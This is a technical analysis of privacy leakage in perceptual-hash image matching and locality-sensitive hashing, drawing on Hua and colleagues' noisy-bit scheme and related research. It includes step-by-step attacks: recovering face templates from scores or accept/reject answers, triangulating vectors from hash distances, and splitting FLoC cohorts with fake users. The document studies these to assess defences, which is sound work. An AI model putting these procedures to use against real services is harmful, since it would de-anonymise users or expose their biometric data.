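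For bucketization, the bound follows from the weights in the matching formula. The most revealing message agrees with one image's hash in all d positions and with the other's in none, so the largest possible ratio is

$$e^{\varepsilon} = \left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^{d} = 19^9 \approx 3.2\times10^{11} \quad\text{for } d=9,\ \gamma=0.05$$

This makes ε about 26.5. Without the flips, it would be infinite. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) describes an ε of 0.1 as relatively strong and an ε of 10 as rather loose. A guarantee of 26.5 is practically worthless, since it would allow a message to turn odds of one in a billion into near certainty.

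The adversary in the simulation still reached only 40% because it had to distinguish the target from all the other images at once. Most of those images agree with the message in about half the positions, so few are as implausible as the worst case. On average, a message that agrees with the target in every position multiplies the target's odds by 1.9⁹, or about 323, which is a billionth of the worst-case factor.

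To meet a respectable ε of 1 with nine bits, the scheme would need to flip each bit with a probability of about 0.47. Near-duplicates that differ in 32 of 256 bits would then show 4.3 mismatches on average, against 4.5 for unrelated images, and the server could no longer tell them apart. Hua and colleagues reject local differential privacy partly for this reason, noting that it often makes results much less correct.

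A large ε can also be misleading, because it describes only the most revealing case. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Epsilon* that two mechanisms with the same ε may leak very different amounts under realistic attacks. For example, a client that sends a single bit of its hash, and flips it with a probability of about three in a trillion, also has an ε of 26.5, but its message can only about double the odds of a match, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

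#### Bayes security

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare an optimal adversary's rate of error after the message, R*, with its rate of error before it, G:

$$\beta = \frac{R^*}{G}$$

A β of 1 means that the message didn't help the adversary, and 0 means that the adversary is always right. If the secret is whether the client's image matches the target, Hua and colleagues' accuracy gain equals 1 − β. Bayes security is the lowest value of β over all prior probabilities of the secrets. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that this minimum occurs when the adversary has narrowed the secret down to the two that are easiest to tell apart and considers them equally likely. For nine bits, each with a 5% chance of being flipped, Bayes security is almost 0. A picture and its photographic negative come close to the worst case, since inverting the brightness reverses nearly every bit of a PDQ hash.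 An adversary that chooses whichever picture matches most of the nine bits would confuse the two about once in 30,000 messages. Even with two unrelated pictures, which differ in half their bits, the adversary would be right about 99% of the time. The client's protection therefore comes from the many other images that might have produced the same message. If an investigator already knows that a suspect received one of two pictures, nine noisy bits will almost certainly reveal which one.

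Bayes security and local differential privacy do not always agree this closely. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that hides one record among a million by usually reporting a random one instead. When ε is 10, it reports the true record only about 2% of the time. An adversary choosing between two equally likely records would be right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance, even though an ε of 10 suggests weak privacy.

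#### Min-entropy leakage

Min-entropy leakage concerns an adversary that gets a single attempt to name the secret. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) describes this as one question of the form "is X = x?". If X is the client's hash and Y the message, the leakage in bits is

$$\mathcal{L}_\infty = \log_2 \frac{\sum_y \Pr[y]\,\max_x \Pr[x\mid y]}{\max_x \Pr[x]}$$

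The fraction divides the average chance of a correct guess after the message by the chance before it. For any set of frequencies, it is at most the sum, over all messages, of the highest probability that any hash gives to that message. With nine noisy bits, there are 512 messages for each set of positions, and the best-fitting hash produces each with probability 0.95⁹. The sum is again about 323, or 8.3 bits, compared with 9 bits if the client flips nothing. If an adversary could name a Twitter client's hash 0.2% of the time by always guessing the most popular one, it could therefore name the hash at most about 65% of the time after the message. According to Gonze and colleagues, the same factor limits the average success of any adversary, with any goal and any prior knowledge. This limit is useful for rare secrets, but not for a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a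 picture shows a person, because 323 times one half is more than 1. It is also an average over all clients, so it is little guide to the risk for a client whose picture is on a watchlist.

#### Comparing two designs without choosing a measure

We can rank some designs without choosing among these scores. Gonze and colleagues use a relation called refinement, under which one mechanism is at least as private as another if it reveals no more to any average-case adversary, whatever that adversary knows or wants. This holds whenever someone could produce the first mechanism's output by processing the second's, without looking at the secret again. An operator that received nine exact bits could flip some of them itself, so nine noisy bits never reveal more than nine exact ones, for any question about the picture. For the same reason, dropping one of the nine bits never reveals more. But the 16-bit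 coarse PDQ hash and nine noisy bits from random positions can't be turned into each other, so refinement doesn't rank them. Hua and colleagues' preference for the nine bits depends on the matching attack and on the images in their data.

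## How much does the answer depend on which images people share?

Hua and colleagues caution that nine noisy bits may perform differently on a service whose users share very different images. Their Twitter simulation covers one collection of pictures and one target, so we can't tell from it how large the difference might be. The rough formula that treats unrelated hashes as coin flips gives a fair idea of the size, although the formula is not in their paper.

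### A base-rate model

Besides the message, this model's only other input is the base rate s, which is the target's share of all client images before the adversary sees any message.

At nine bits, the model's precision is within two percentage points of the Twitter simulation's, with and without noise. At eight bits without noise, the model gives a precision of 34%, compared with 37% in the simulation. Part of this gap comes from rounding 2,533 requests out of 1.2 million to 0.2%. With 0.21%, the model gives 35%. At ten bits, Hua and colleagues report only the accuracy gain, 45%, which corresponds to a precision of roughly 65%. The model gives 67%. An error of two or three percentage points is small compared with the differences between services.

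Since each agreeing noiseless bit doubles the odds, a match becomes more likely than not when 2ᵈ exceeds (1 − s)/s. The number of bits needed is therefore about

$$d \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{s}$$

The limit is 9.0 bits for a picture that makes up 0.2% of requests, 12.3 bits for one at 0.02%, and 19.9 bits for one in a million. Halving the popularity of the target lets the client send one more bit at the same risk. Noise of 5% makes each agreeing bit worth about 0.93 of a noiseless one, which raises the limit for the Twitter target from 9.0 to 9.7 bits. Nine noisy bits therefore keep the adversary under the 50% line for that target, but ten would take it to 55%. The designer has to know how popular the most popular picture is, which can't be learned from the hash function.

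### The 4chan simulation

Hua and colleagues repeated their simulation on images from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. This time the client they had in mind was a small site with few moderators, which may want to check its images against a larger company's database without telling that company what its users post. They used 1.2 million posts from the board's "politically incorrect" section between July 2018 and October 2019, with 750,000 distinct PDQ hashes. People on this board repeated images much less than people on Twitter did. 78% of the hashes belonged to only one image, and the most popular image appeared in only 0.02% of posts, or about 240.

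With 12 bits, the adversary's precision stayed below 50% at every noise level and every required recall. The model gives a precision of 45% without noise and 31% with 5% noise. On the Twitter data, where the top picture is ten times as common, the model gives 89% for 12 bits without noise, so the same message would meet the privacy goal on one service but fail badly on the other.

At 16 bits the protection failed on 4chan too. The adversary reached 89.5% precision against randomly chosen positions and 96.6% against the coarse PDQ hash, while the model predicts 93%. These percentages depend on very few posts. If the target had 240 posts, 89.5% means about 28 unrelated posts matched it, compared with the 18 expected if each bit were a fair coin flip. A few edited copies of the target could account for the other ten, but so could rounding in the 0.02% figure. For the coarse hash, 96.6% means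 about eight unrelated posts matched. That scheme always uses the same 16 bits, so its result depends on how common one particular code is, and a different target might have been hidden much better or much worse.

Sending 12 bits also reduces the server's work. With settings that still found at least 95% of similar images at a threshold of 32, the bucket held 2.1% of the database, compared with 9.3% on Twitter. Both figures are close to what the fair-coin assumption predicts. If the server admits every image with at most two mismatches, 1.9% of unrelated images would get in by chance with 12 bits, and 9.0% with nine.

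A site that queries on behalf of its users can protect them further by removing repeated queries. Hua and colleagues mention this, but their simulation counts every post as a query. If the site sent each distinct hash only once, the most popular image would account for one query in 750,000, and a query that matched it on all 12 bits would come from that image about 0.5% of the time. But the database's owner would still receive the query, and might care more about whether the site has the picture at all than about which query came from it.

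### Common pictures, rare pictures and suspects

Full agreement in nine noisy positions multiplies the odds of a match by about 323, whichever picture is the target. The odds start higher for a more popular target, so they also end higher. This is why Hua and colleagues used the most popular hash as their target.

| Before the message | An example | After nine agreeing noisy bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | A picture that hardly anyone shares | 0.03% |
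| 1 in 256,000 | The average hash in the Twitter data | 0.13% |
| 0.02% | The most popular 4chan image | 6% |
| 0.2% | The most popular Twitter image | 39% |
| 1% | A picture that dominates the day's messages | 77% |
| 10% | A picture the operator already suspects | 97% |

A "match" verdict on a random client would be right half the time at a base rate of about 0.31%. Nearly every picture on Twitter has a much lower base rate, so the verdict would be wrong far more than half the time.

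For a rare picture, such as a photograph of a leaked document, the verdict would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. But the operator can still use the message to shorten a list. Among a million unrelated messages, about 1,950 would agree with the document by chance, so the operator could set aside the other 998,000, with a 37% risk of discarding the one it wants. An advertiser could do nothing with 1,950 names, but a security service with other records to search might find them very useful.

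A longer watchlist does not make the verdicts more reliable. Each extra picture adds true matches, but also a one in 512 chance that an unrelated message matches it. An operator looking for 100 pictures, each with a base rate of one in a million, would flag about 18% of all messages, and only about 0.04% of those flags would be correct. With a list of 50,000 files, as long as the one police used in Xinjiang, nearly 100 entries would match each message by chance. Nine noisy bits are therefore a poor tool for screening a population for rare pictures, though they expose widely shared ones much more.

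### How often do people repeat pictures in private messages?

The closest evidence on private chats comes from public WhatsApp groups, which anyone with an invitation link can join, and from users who donate their message histories.

For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues collected images from public political groups around elections in three countries. They treated images that shared a perceptual hash as a single picture.

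| Collection | Images posted | Distinct images | Posts per distinct image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Brazil | 416,000 | 258,000 | 1.6 |
| WhatsApp, India | 810,000 | 509,000 | 1.6 |
| WhatsApp, Indonesia | 21,000 | 16,000 | 1.3 |
| 4chan | 1,200,000 | 750,000 | 1.6 |
| Twitter | 1,200,000 | 256,000 | 4.7 |

By this measure, the WhatsApp groups resemble 4chan. Members posted nearly 80% of the images only once, and a few images more than 100 times. A picture that appeared 100 times in the Brazilian groups would have a base rate of 0.024%, and if nine noisy bits agreed, the probability would rise to about 7%. The pattern is similar in the 174 public groups connected with the Venezuelan refugee crisis that *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020) examines. Members of those groups shared 55.2% of the recurring images only twice.

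All these groups are public, and Melo and colleagues chose theirs for political discussion, where people have a motive to spread the same material. In the donated Indian and Brazilian data behind *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), the vast majority of messages were not forwards, and only about 1% carried WhatsApp's label for content forwarded five or more times in a row. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) covers 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and reports 74,037 messages with that label, in 2,364 groups, but it excludes groups with five or fewer participants. One-to-one chats may well repeat pictures even less often, since people use them for their own photographs, but these data cannot confirm it.

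So a private messenger's average base rates are probably lower than Twitter's, which favours the client, but averages over several months hide short bursts. Among images that reached at least two groups in the data of Melo and colleagues, 80% were first and last shared within two days. Suppose a picture appeared 100 times in the Brazilian groups, all within two days. Its base rate over the two and a half months is 0.024%, but during those two days it makes up about 0.9% of all images, if the groups were equally busy throughout. With nine agreeing noisy bits, the probability of a match is then 75% instead of 7%. The operator sees when each message arrives, so it can use the base rate for that day. Hua and colleagues' simulation pools nearly four months of tweets, so a real operator could do better than the simulation against a picture in the news.

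A service could raise the base rate by accident. To save computation, a messenger might check only pictures that have been forwarded many times, since these are the most likely to include known disinformation. If they made up 1% of all pictures, a widely forwarded picture with an overall base rate of 0.02% would account for 2% of the queries. Nine agreeing noisy bits would then raise the probability that a query is for that picture from 2% to 87%. The other 99% of pictures, including most family photographs, would reveal nothing because the client would never send a query about them.

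### What the operator knows about the client

Like timing, the group a message came from is side information that can help an attacker, but it changes only the prior odds. The recurring pictures in *Networks in a World Unknown* appeared in only 96 of the 174 groups, so a message from one of the other 78 would be much less likely to contain one.

If the operator already puts a 10% probability on a match, nine agreeing noisy bits raise it to 97%. This is demanding because the 10% must apply to one particular message. If the operator sees a 10% chance that the picture is somewhere among a client's next hundred messages, each message starts at only 0.1%, and agreement on all nine bits raises it to 24%. But an investigation can quickly narrow the candidates. If an investigator knows that one of 50 messages sent from an office on a certain afternoon carried a leaked document, each message starts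 at 2%, and agreement on all nine bits raises it to 87%, even before the investigator compares the other 49.

A setting that keeps precision below 50% for the most popular picture in tests on the general public therefore does not guarantee the same for a journalist's source or a known dissident. To keep the probability that a match is correct below 50% when the prior probability is 10%, the client could send at most three bits, with or without 5% noise. An eighth of unrelated images match any three bits by chance, and the server would also have to allow some mismatched bits to find edited copies, so its buckets would hold a large part of the database.

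### Counting near-duplicates as matches

So far, a match has meant an identical hash. Counting edited copies as matches too raises the base rate, but each bit then gives weaker evidence, because an edited copy's bits agree with the target's less often than an exact copy's do.

If a copy's hash differs from the target's in t of 256 bits, and the client flips each bit with probability γ, a sampled bit agrees with the target with probability

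$$a = \left(1-\frac{t}{256}\right)(1-\gamma) + \frac{t}{256}\,\gamma$$

An unrelated image agrees on each bit half the time, so d agreeing bits multiply the odds by about (2a)ᵈ. The figures below assume nine bits, 5% noise and, for the edits, the average distances McKeown and Buchanan measured.

| The client's version of the picture | Bits that differ | Factor from nine agreeing bits |
|---|---|---|
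| Same hash | 0 | 323 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 | 300 |
| Enlarged by half | 6 | 260 |
| Small thumbnail | 18 | 170 |
| Watermark in the corner | 26 | 130 |
| Lower recommended threshold | 32 | 100 |
| Upper recommended threshold | 70 | 20 |

The evidence is only slightly weaker for compressed or enlarged copies, and the higher base rate easily outweighs this loss. Suppose that exact copies of a picture make up 0.2% of requests and heavily compressed copies another 0.2%. After nine agreeing noisy bits, the probability that the client has the picture in either version is 55%. The probability that the client has the exact hash is only 29%, so the scheme seems to meet its goal comfortably if only exact copies are counted. If the extra copies were at a distance of 32 instead, the probability for either version would be 46%.

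How often this happens depends on how many near-duplicates real pictures have. Hua and colleagues counted them for each client request and call this count the image's neighbourhood size. When they counted only identical hashes, 84% of requests involved an image that shared its hash with fewer than ten others. Only 2.85% of requests had more than 100 images in the neighbourhood at a threshold of 32, and 5.23% did at a threshold of 70. Even 100 requests out of 1.2 million is a base rate below 0.01%, which nine agreeing noisy bits could raise to at most 3%. For at least nine requests in ten, the operator's verdicts would still almost always be wrong with a wider match.

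Images from ShareChat, an Indian social network, give similar figures. *Characterising User Content on a Multi-lingual Social Network* (2020) grouped 560,000 of them by PDQ distance, with a threshold of 31, into more than 400,000 clusters. About 54,000 clusters held between two and ten images, and roughly 2,000 held more. The largest held 261 images, or 0.05% of the total. If each image were one request, nine agreeing noisy bits would give a match probability of at most 13% for any picture in that cluster.

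The most shared images matter most to the 50% goal, and near-duplicates may add little to their counts. *Stop the [Image] Steal* (2022) ranks images about alleged fraud in the 2020 American election by how often Twitter users shared them. When the analysis also grouped images whose 64-bit hashes differed in up to 14 bits, the top ten kept their order, and the 37 most popular images were the same as before. Rankings can stay the same while every count rises, so this doesn't rule out many edited copies. But it is consistent with retweeting, which passes on the same file and therefore the same hash. Exact counts would miss more of a picture's circulation where people save it, crop it and upload it again.

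### When unrelated images are not fair coins

For PDQ and a broad mix of photographs, the fair-coin assumption is a good approximation. Among the unrelated pairs that McKeown and Buchanan compared, the distance had a standard deviation of 3.21% of the hash length, compared with 3.13% for 256 independent fair coins. In this respect, PDQ behaves like 243 independent bits. By the same calculation, Apple's NeuralHash behaves like 69 independent bits instead of 96. Blockhash, which compares the average brightness of blocks, behaves like 41 instead of 256, so the assumption would be much less accurate for a service that used it.

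Even with PDQ, the assumption weakens when a service's pictures share a layout. Dalins and colleagues found uneven bits in abuse images, and the unevenness shrank when they added lawful pornography and ordinary photographs. Suppose that in a specialised collection each of the nine sampled bits is 1 in 60% of pictures. If the target has a 1 in all nine positions, about 1% of unrelated pictures match it, five times as many as fair coins would give. For a target with a base rate of 0.2%, precision without noise falls from 51% to 17%. If the target has nine zeros instead, very few unrelated pictures match, and precision rises to 88%. Most targets would fall between these extremes, but the example shows that a picture is harder to confirm when it resembles many others in the collection. The easiest picture to confirm may therefore be a fairly popular one that looks unlike the rest.

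When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every photograph, unrelated PDQ hashes differed in 47.9% of their bits on average instead of 50%. That difference raises the chance that nine bits all agree by more than 40%, and it lowers the precision in the Twitter example from 51% to about 42%. A shared watermark matters less, since the hashes of watermarked pictures differed in 49.4% of their bits on average.

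Memes and screenshots share much more than a border. *MONET* (2026), which describes the cleaning of a very large image collection, gives examples of unrelated pictures whose 64-bit pHash codes differ in a single bit because the pictures share a coarse layout and similar colours. PDQ builds on the older pHash, which also keeps only low frequencies, but fewer of them than PDQ does. *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media* (2020) removed screenshots and other images with one dominant background colour before matching, because earlier work had found pHash ineffective on them. Faces cause similar trouble for NeuralHash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found collisions among portraits after about 2¹⁶ pictures, whereas 96 independent fair bits would require around 2⁴⁸.

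When the target follows a common template, these failures mostly lower the adversary's precision, but they also affect other people. If the target is a political meme, someone who sends a harmless joke in the same format is more likely than a random client to trigger a false match. An adversary that knows the real hashes can allow for this, because Hua and colleagues' theorem uses the actual bits of every rival image instead of coin flips. An operator that relied on the simple model would be too confident about memes and screenshots, and not confident enough about pictures with an unusual composition. To guarantee precision below 50%, a designer would therefore have to simulate the attack on the service's own pictures, using unusual targets as well as the most popular one. Hua and colleagues tested only the most popular target on each site.

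## What do several embeddings reveal that one does not?

Nine noisy bits keep the operator's precision below 50% when it has one message and a target picture to compare it with. But a real service receives millions of messages, which the operator can also compare with each other. It may then learn that two clients have the same picture without knowing what the picture is, or collect several messages about one picture and remove the noise.

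### Linking two embeddings

If clients send full perceptual hashes, the operator can link two images with one distance computation, by checking whether their hashes lie within the threshold T of each other. This also works for private photographs that appear in no database. An operator that compares all the hashes in its logs could map who passes pictures to whom. A million hashes form about 500 billion pairs. If PDQ bits were independent coin flips, fewer than one of these pairs would fall within a threshold of 70 by chance, though memes and screenshots would produce more false links.

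Learned embeddings can link two different photographs of the same person. Two companies that use the same face encoder could therefore find their common customers by comparing stored vectors.

The 16-bit coarse PDQ hash makes linking only slightly harder, since two unrelated pictures share a code about once in 65,536 pairs. If the operator initially estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that two friends have just received the same picture, identical codes raise that estimate to 98.5%.

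Random positions hide links much better, because the operator can compare two messages directly only at positions that both clients happened to pick. Each of the d positions in the first message has a d/256 chance of appearing in the second, so the average overlap is

$$E\big[\,|I_1 \cap I_2|\,\big] = d\cdot\frac{d}{256} = \frac{d^2}{256}$$

For nine positions this is 81/256, or about 0.32. If both messages come from the same hash and each client flips bits with probability 0.05, the two bits at a shared position agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Bits from unrelated hashes agree half the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a common source by 1.81, and each disagreement divides them by about 5.

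| Positions in common | How often this happens | Factor on the odds if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 24.4% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 5.9 |

In nearly three quarters of cases, the operator has nothing to compare. The chance that two random Twitter requests contain the same hash is at most 0.2%, the share of the most popular hash. Even if three positions agree, that chance rises to no more than 1.2%.

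The overlap matters most for pictures that the operator has never seen, but the operator can also link messages through pictures it knows. If two messages each match the most popular Twitter picture in all nine positions, each has about a 39% chance of containing it. The chance that both contain it is about 15%, up from 0.0004% before the messages arrived, even if the operator has no other reason to connect the two clients. Hua and colleagues mention that their framework could be used to study linking but leave this to future work, so these figures rest on the fair-coin model alone.

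### Several messages about one picture

The protection fails much faster when the operator knows that several messages came from the same picture. Hua and colleagues extend their formula to q messages, each with its own random positions and flips. Write m_j(v) for the number of mismatches between the hash v and the j-th message, and add these up:

$$\delta(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{q} m_j(v)$$

As with one message, the adversary multiplies each hash's frequency by the probability that it would have produced the bits received, now qd of them instead of d:

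$$W(v) = D_F(v)\,\gamma^{\,\delta(v)}(1-\gamma)^{\,qd-\delta(v)}$$

The probability of a match is the target's product divided by the sum of the products for all hashes:

$$\frac{W(v_{adv})}{\sum_{v'} W(v')}$$

Hua and colleagues repeated their Twitter simulation with this formula. With nine bits and 5% noise, two messages were enough to raise the adversary's best precision to almost 100%. They explain that two sets of nine positions rarely overlap, so two messages reveal about as much as one 18-bit message.

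The fair-coin model agrees. Eighteen agreeing noisy bits multiply the odds of a match by 1.9¹⁸, or about 104,000. For a picture that makes up 0.2% of requests, this gives a probability of 99.5%. Noise still spoils some of the 18 bits. With one message, accepting a single mismatch cut precision from 39% to 9%, but with two messages the adversary can afford to tolerate a mismatch or two:

| Mismatches the adversary accepts in two messages | Share of matches it finds | Precision |
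|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 99.5% |
| One or none | 77% | 96% |
| Two or fewer | 94% | 74% |

Rare pictures also lose their protection, but after a few more messages. For a picture with a base rate of one in a million, the probability is 0.03% after one message whose bits all agree, and 9% after two. After four messages, the operator could be 97% sure even if two of the 36 bits disagreed.

With enough messages, the operator doesn't need a list of candidate pictures. Hua and colleagues point out that it will eventually see every position in the hash several times and can take a majority vote at each one. If it guesses the positions it hasn't seen, its copy of the hash would have about 29 wrong bits on average after 50 messages and about 8 after 100. Both averages are below 32, the lower recommended threshold for PDQ, so the operator would have a usable hash of a picture it had never seen.

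A single picture could easily produce this many messages, because when someone posts it to a group of 100 people, 100 phones may query the service within minutes. The matching service alone can't link these queries, but Hua and colleagues warn that an adversary with access to both the matching service and the messaging platform might use the traffic to link them.

### Caching and shared randomness

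Hua and colleagues suggest two fixes. In the simpler one, the client stores the pictures it has recently checked, along with the answers. If a new picture is very close to an old one, the client reuses the old answer and sends nothing. This prevents one client from sending repeated queries about similar pictures, but it doesn't help when many clients receive the same picture. A stored answer can also go out of date if the service later adds the picture to its database.

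The other fix makes the randomness repeatable. A group of clients shares a secret key, and each client feeds the key and the picture's hash into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. This output sets the positions and the flips. Every client in the group then sends the same message for the same picture, so the operator learns nothing more about the picture's content from a second copy.

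Hua and colleagues simulated repeated queries with fixed positions and found that the adversary's best precision stayed around 50% even after five queries. We should expect this if clients reuse the positions but make new flips each time. The operator can then average out the flips, but it recovers only nine exact bits, which gave 53% precision in the single-message simulation. If the key also fixes the flips, the operator can't average them out, and precision should stay near the original 40%.

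The new weakness is that messages become easy to link. There are about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose nine positions out of 256, so two different hashes will almost never get the same set. The list of positions therefore works as a serial number for the picture. Even if the messages are encrypted, the operator can see which clients in the group have the same picture and count how often each serial number occurs. If one picture dominates public social media on a given day, the most common serial number that day probably belongs to it, and the guess would be stronger if the nine bits also matched. The 50% figure applies only to an operator that ignores these counts.

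Edited copies weaken the repair further. A pseudorandom function gives unrelated outputs for two hashes that differ in a single bit, and heavy JPEG compression changes at least one bit of most PDQ hashes. Clients with slightly different copies of the same picture would therefore send independent messages, which the operator could combine almost as before.

The key is also a weak point, because if one dishonest client gives it to the operator, the operator can compute the exact message for any target picture and recognise that picture with near certainty. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that malicious client software could undermine the scheme, and they are unsure whether repeated queries or linking is the greater risk in practice. A separate key for each chat group would at least limit linking to people who already receive the same pictures, but a picture that spread through many groups would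 again produce many independent messages.

### Distances to known points locate an unknown one

A service can keep its codes secret and release only how similar two items are. A single distance reveals very little about a vector with hundreds of coordinates, but several distances to known points can determine its position. In a plane, the distance to one known point narrows the possible positions to a circle, a second distance usually narrows them to two points, and a third identifies the correct one.

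Riazi, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search*, apply this "triangulation" attack to locality-sensitive hashes. These are codes built so that similar inputs agree in more positions than dissimilar ones. Their example is a dating site that holds only the codes of its members' profiles. One common code of this kind, SimHash, draws random planes through the origin and records in each bit on which side of a plane the vector lies. Two vectors at an angle θ get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π, so the share of matching bits gives an estimate of the angle. The attack on a target with D attributes runs as follows:

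1. The adversary invents D + 1 random profiles and obtains their codes.
2. For each profile, it counts the bits m, out of l, that agree with the target's code.
3. It estimates the angle as θ ≈ π(1 − m/l). For vectors of length 1, the distance is then 2 sin(θ/2).
4. Each distance defines a sphere around one invented profile. Starting from a random guess, the adversary moves to the nearest point on each sphere in turn and repeats this until the guess settles.

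The adversary can do this without knowing the random planes, because it only compares finished codes. Each estimate is rough. With 64 bits, an estimate of an angle near 90 degrees is typically off by about 11 degrees. Riazi and colleagues tested the attack on medical records of 5,700 patients, with 186 features each, and on 8,378 survey samples about speed dating, with 190 features each. Over 100 attacks, the recovered records were on average substantially closer to the truth than random guesses, though not exact. Adding reference points eventually stops reducing the error, because the target's code contains a limited number of bits.

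Riazi and colleagues argue that a search service has to recognise close neighbours but has no need to measure the distance between strangers. Their repair merges k ordinary hash values into one bit. If two items agree on an ordinary value with probability P, they agree on the merged bit with probability

$$\frac{P^k+1}{2}$$

With SimHash and k = 12, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 agree on about 64% of the merged bits, while two with a similarity of 0.75 agree on 52%. For less similar vectors, agreement is so close to 50% that an adversary learns almost nothing about their distance. But an adversary that can invent a profile close to the target can still measure how close the two are.

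#### Exact scores

When a service returns exact scores, the adversary doesn't have to estimate anything. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, attack face recognition systems that store every vector under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare encrypted vectors without decrypting them. The attacker never sees the stored vector f. It submits vectors q_i of its own, claims to be the target, and receives a score for each. With cosine similarity and vectors of length 1, each score f · q_i is already a linear equation in the unknown coordinates. With squared distances s_i, the attacker subtracts the last score from each of the others to remove the unknown length of f:

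$$s_i - s_{d+1} = -2\,f\cdot(q_i-q_{d+1}) + \lVert q_i\rVert^2 - \lVert q_{d+1}\rVert^2$$

For face vectors with 512 coordinates, 513 queries to a system that returned squared distances were enough to recover the vector up to rounding error. An older method, which makes small changes to a vector and uses the scores to guide the next change, still had a large error after 4,000 queries.

*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, cuts the number of queries to about 50, with an error below 1%. Its queries follow the directions in which real face vectors vary most, whereas random queries mostly measure directions in which faces hardly differ.

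Commercial services rarely accept raw vectors, but an attacker may be able to use photographs instead. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an attack that uses the attacker's own face encoder in place of the service's. Different well-trained face encoders tend to place faces in nearly the same positions relative to each other. The attacker submits photographs whose vectors in its own encoder are almost at right angles to each other, and treats the returned scores as the target's approximate coordinates in that encoder's space. If the service reports a "confidence" instead of a cosine similarity, the attacker first estimates how to convert between them. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) lists profile verification, photo similarity checks and "find look-alikes" functions as possible sources of such scores.

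#### Yes-or-no answers

Hiding the scores slows the attack down but doesn't stop it. If the system only accepts or rejects, Rahimi and colleagues look for the edge of the region it accepts:

1. The attacker submits face vectors until the system accepts one. If the system wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, this takes about 100 attempts.
2. From the accepted vector, the attacker moves in a random direction to a point that the system rejects.
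3. It halves the interval between the two points 20 times, which leads almost exactly to the edge.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has 513 points on the edge. All of them are at the same distance from the target, so the equation for squared distances gives the centre.

The attack takes about 10,360 queries. In the follow-up's tests, it recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the targets to within 1% of the system's threshold. Rahimi and colleagues then cut the number of queries to about 2,000 by adding an image generator that restricts the search to vectors real faces could produce.

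Encrypting the stored vectors offers no protection here, because the attacker uses only the system's normal answers. A strict limit on failed attempts would be a much greater obstacle. The attacker must also be able to submit vectors it has constructed, for example by controlling the camera device.

Perceptual hashes are much harder to attack this way, because a random string is almost never close enough to a given PDQ hash to get the first "yes". An attacker with a near-duplicate of the picture could start from its hash, move to the edge of the accepted region and flip one bit at a time. This would recover the stored hash in about 264 queries, but the attacker would already know what the picture shows.

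### Google's FLoC

The largest trial of locality-sensitive hashing as a privacy measure was Google's 2021 test of FLoC, a proposal to show people targeted advertising without revealing their browsing histories. The browser computed a 50-bit SimHash from the domains a user had visited in the past week. A server then grouped users whose SimHashes began with the same bits into about 33,000 cohorts of at least 2,000 people. Websites saw only each user's cohort number.

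*Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, by Turati, Kubicek and colleagues, describes several ways to uncover what a FLoC cohort number hides about a user. The simplest is to collect the user's numbers over several weeks. At least 2,000 users share each number, but the browser computes a new SimHash every week, and the numbers from two weeks can form about a billion combinations. The paper cites Berke and colleagues, who emulated FLoC on real browsing data and found that 95% of users could be identified after four weeks.

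An attacker can also force a cohort to split. The server divides a cohort whenever both halves would have enough members, so the attacker adds fake users whose SimHashes begin with the target's known bits. After the split, the target's new cohort number reveals one more bit. After about 11 rounds, the target would be the only real user in the cohort.

To create these users, the attacker needs browsing histories with a chosen SimHash z. In FLoC, public code turns each domain i into a fixed list of random-looking numbers η_ij. The browser adds up the lists of all visited domains and keeps only the signs of the totals. Turati and colleagues start with a list of n candidate domains and let a solver decide which to keep, with x_i = 1 for a domain that stays and 0 for one that goes:

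$$\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad (2z_j-1)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\eta_{ij}\,x_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every bit } j$$

Each constraint forces one total to have the sign that z requires. The solver started from lists of 32 entries and found a match for 95% of them with 10-bit SimHashes, 64% with 15 bits and 34% with 20 bits, in about six seconds or less on average. FLoC used 13 to 20 bits to form its cohorts. An attacker can try more lists when one fails, so these rates are high enough to produce fake users in bulk.

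A history can have the target's SimHash without resembling the target's real history. To find closer matches, Turati and colleagues trained a neural network to generate plausible histories, then used the solver to cut each one down to a subset with the target's SimHash. They had no public browsing data, so they used lists of films people had watched, as Google had done in its evaluation. They report recovering 10% or more of the history for at least 30% of users.

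This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the test used only five target histories, with 15-bit SimHashes, and most of the overlap didn't come from the hash. The network generated its lists without the target's SimHash, and about 9% of the films on them were already correct, presumably because many people watch the same popular films. Matching the SimHash raised the share to about 12%. Lists that began as random films reached only about 1% even after matching. Turati and colleagues expect an attacker to do better by combining several weeks of SimHashes, since people keep returning to the same websites, but they didn't test this.

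## Can a picture be rebuilt from its perceptual hash?

Most of the network's correct film guesses in the FLoC experiment came from patterns in what people usually watch, and the SimHash added little. It is similarly hard to tell how much the hash contributes in attacks that try to rebuild a picture from its perceptual hash, because a network trained on many portraits can generate a convincing face whatever the hash contains. These attacks matter most for private photographs, because an adversary can't run the matching attack on a picture it has never seen.

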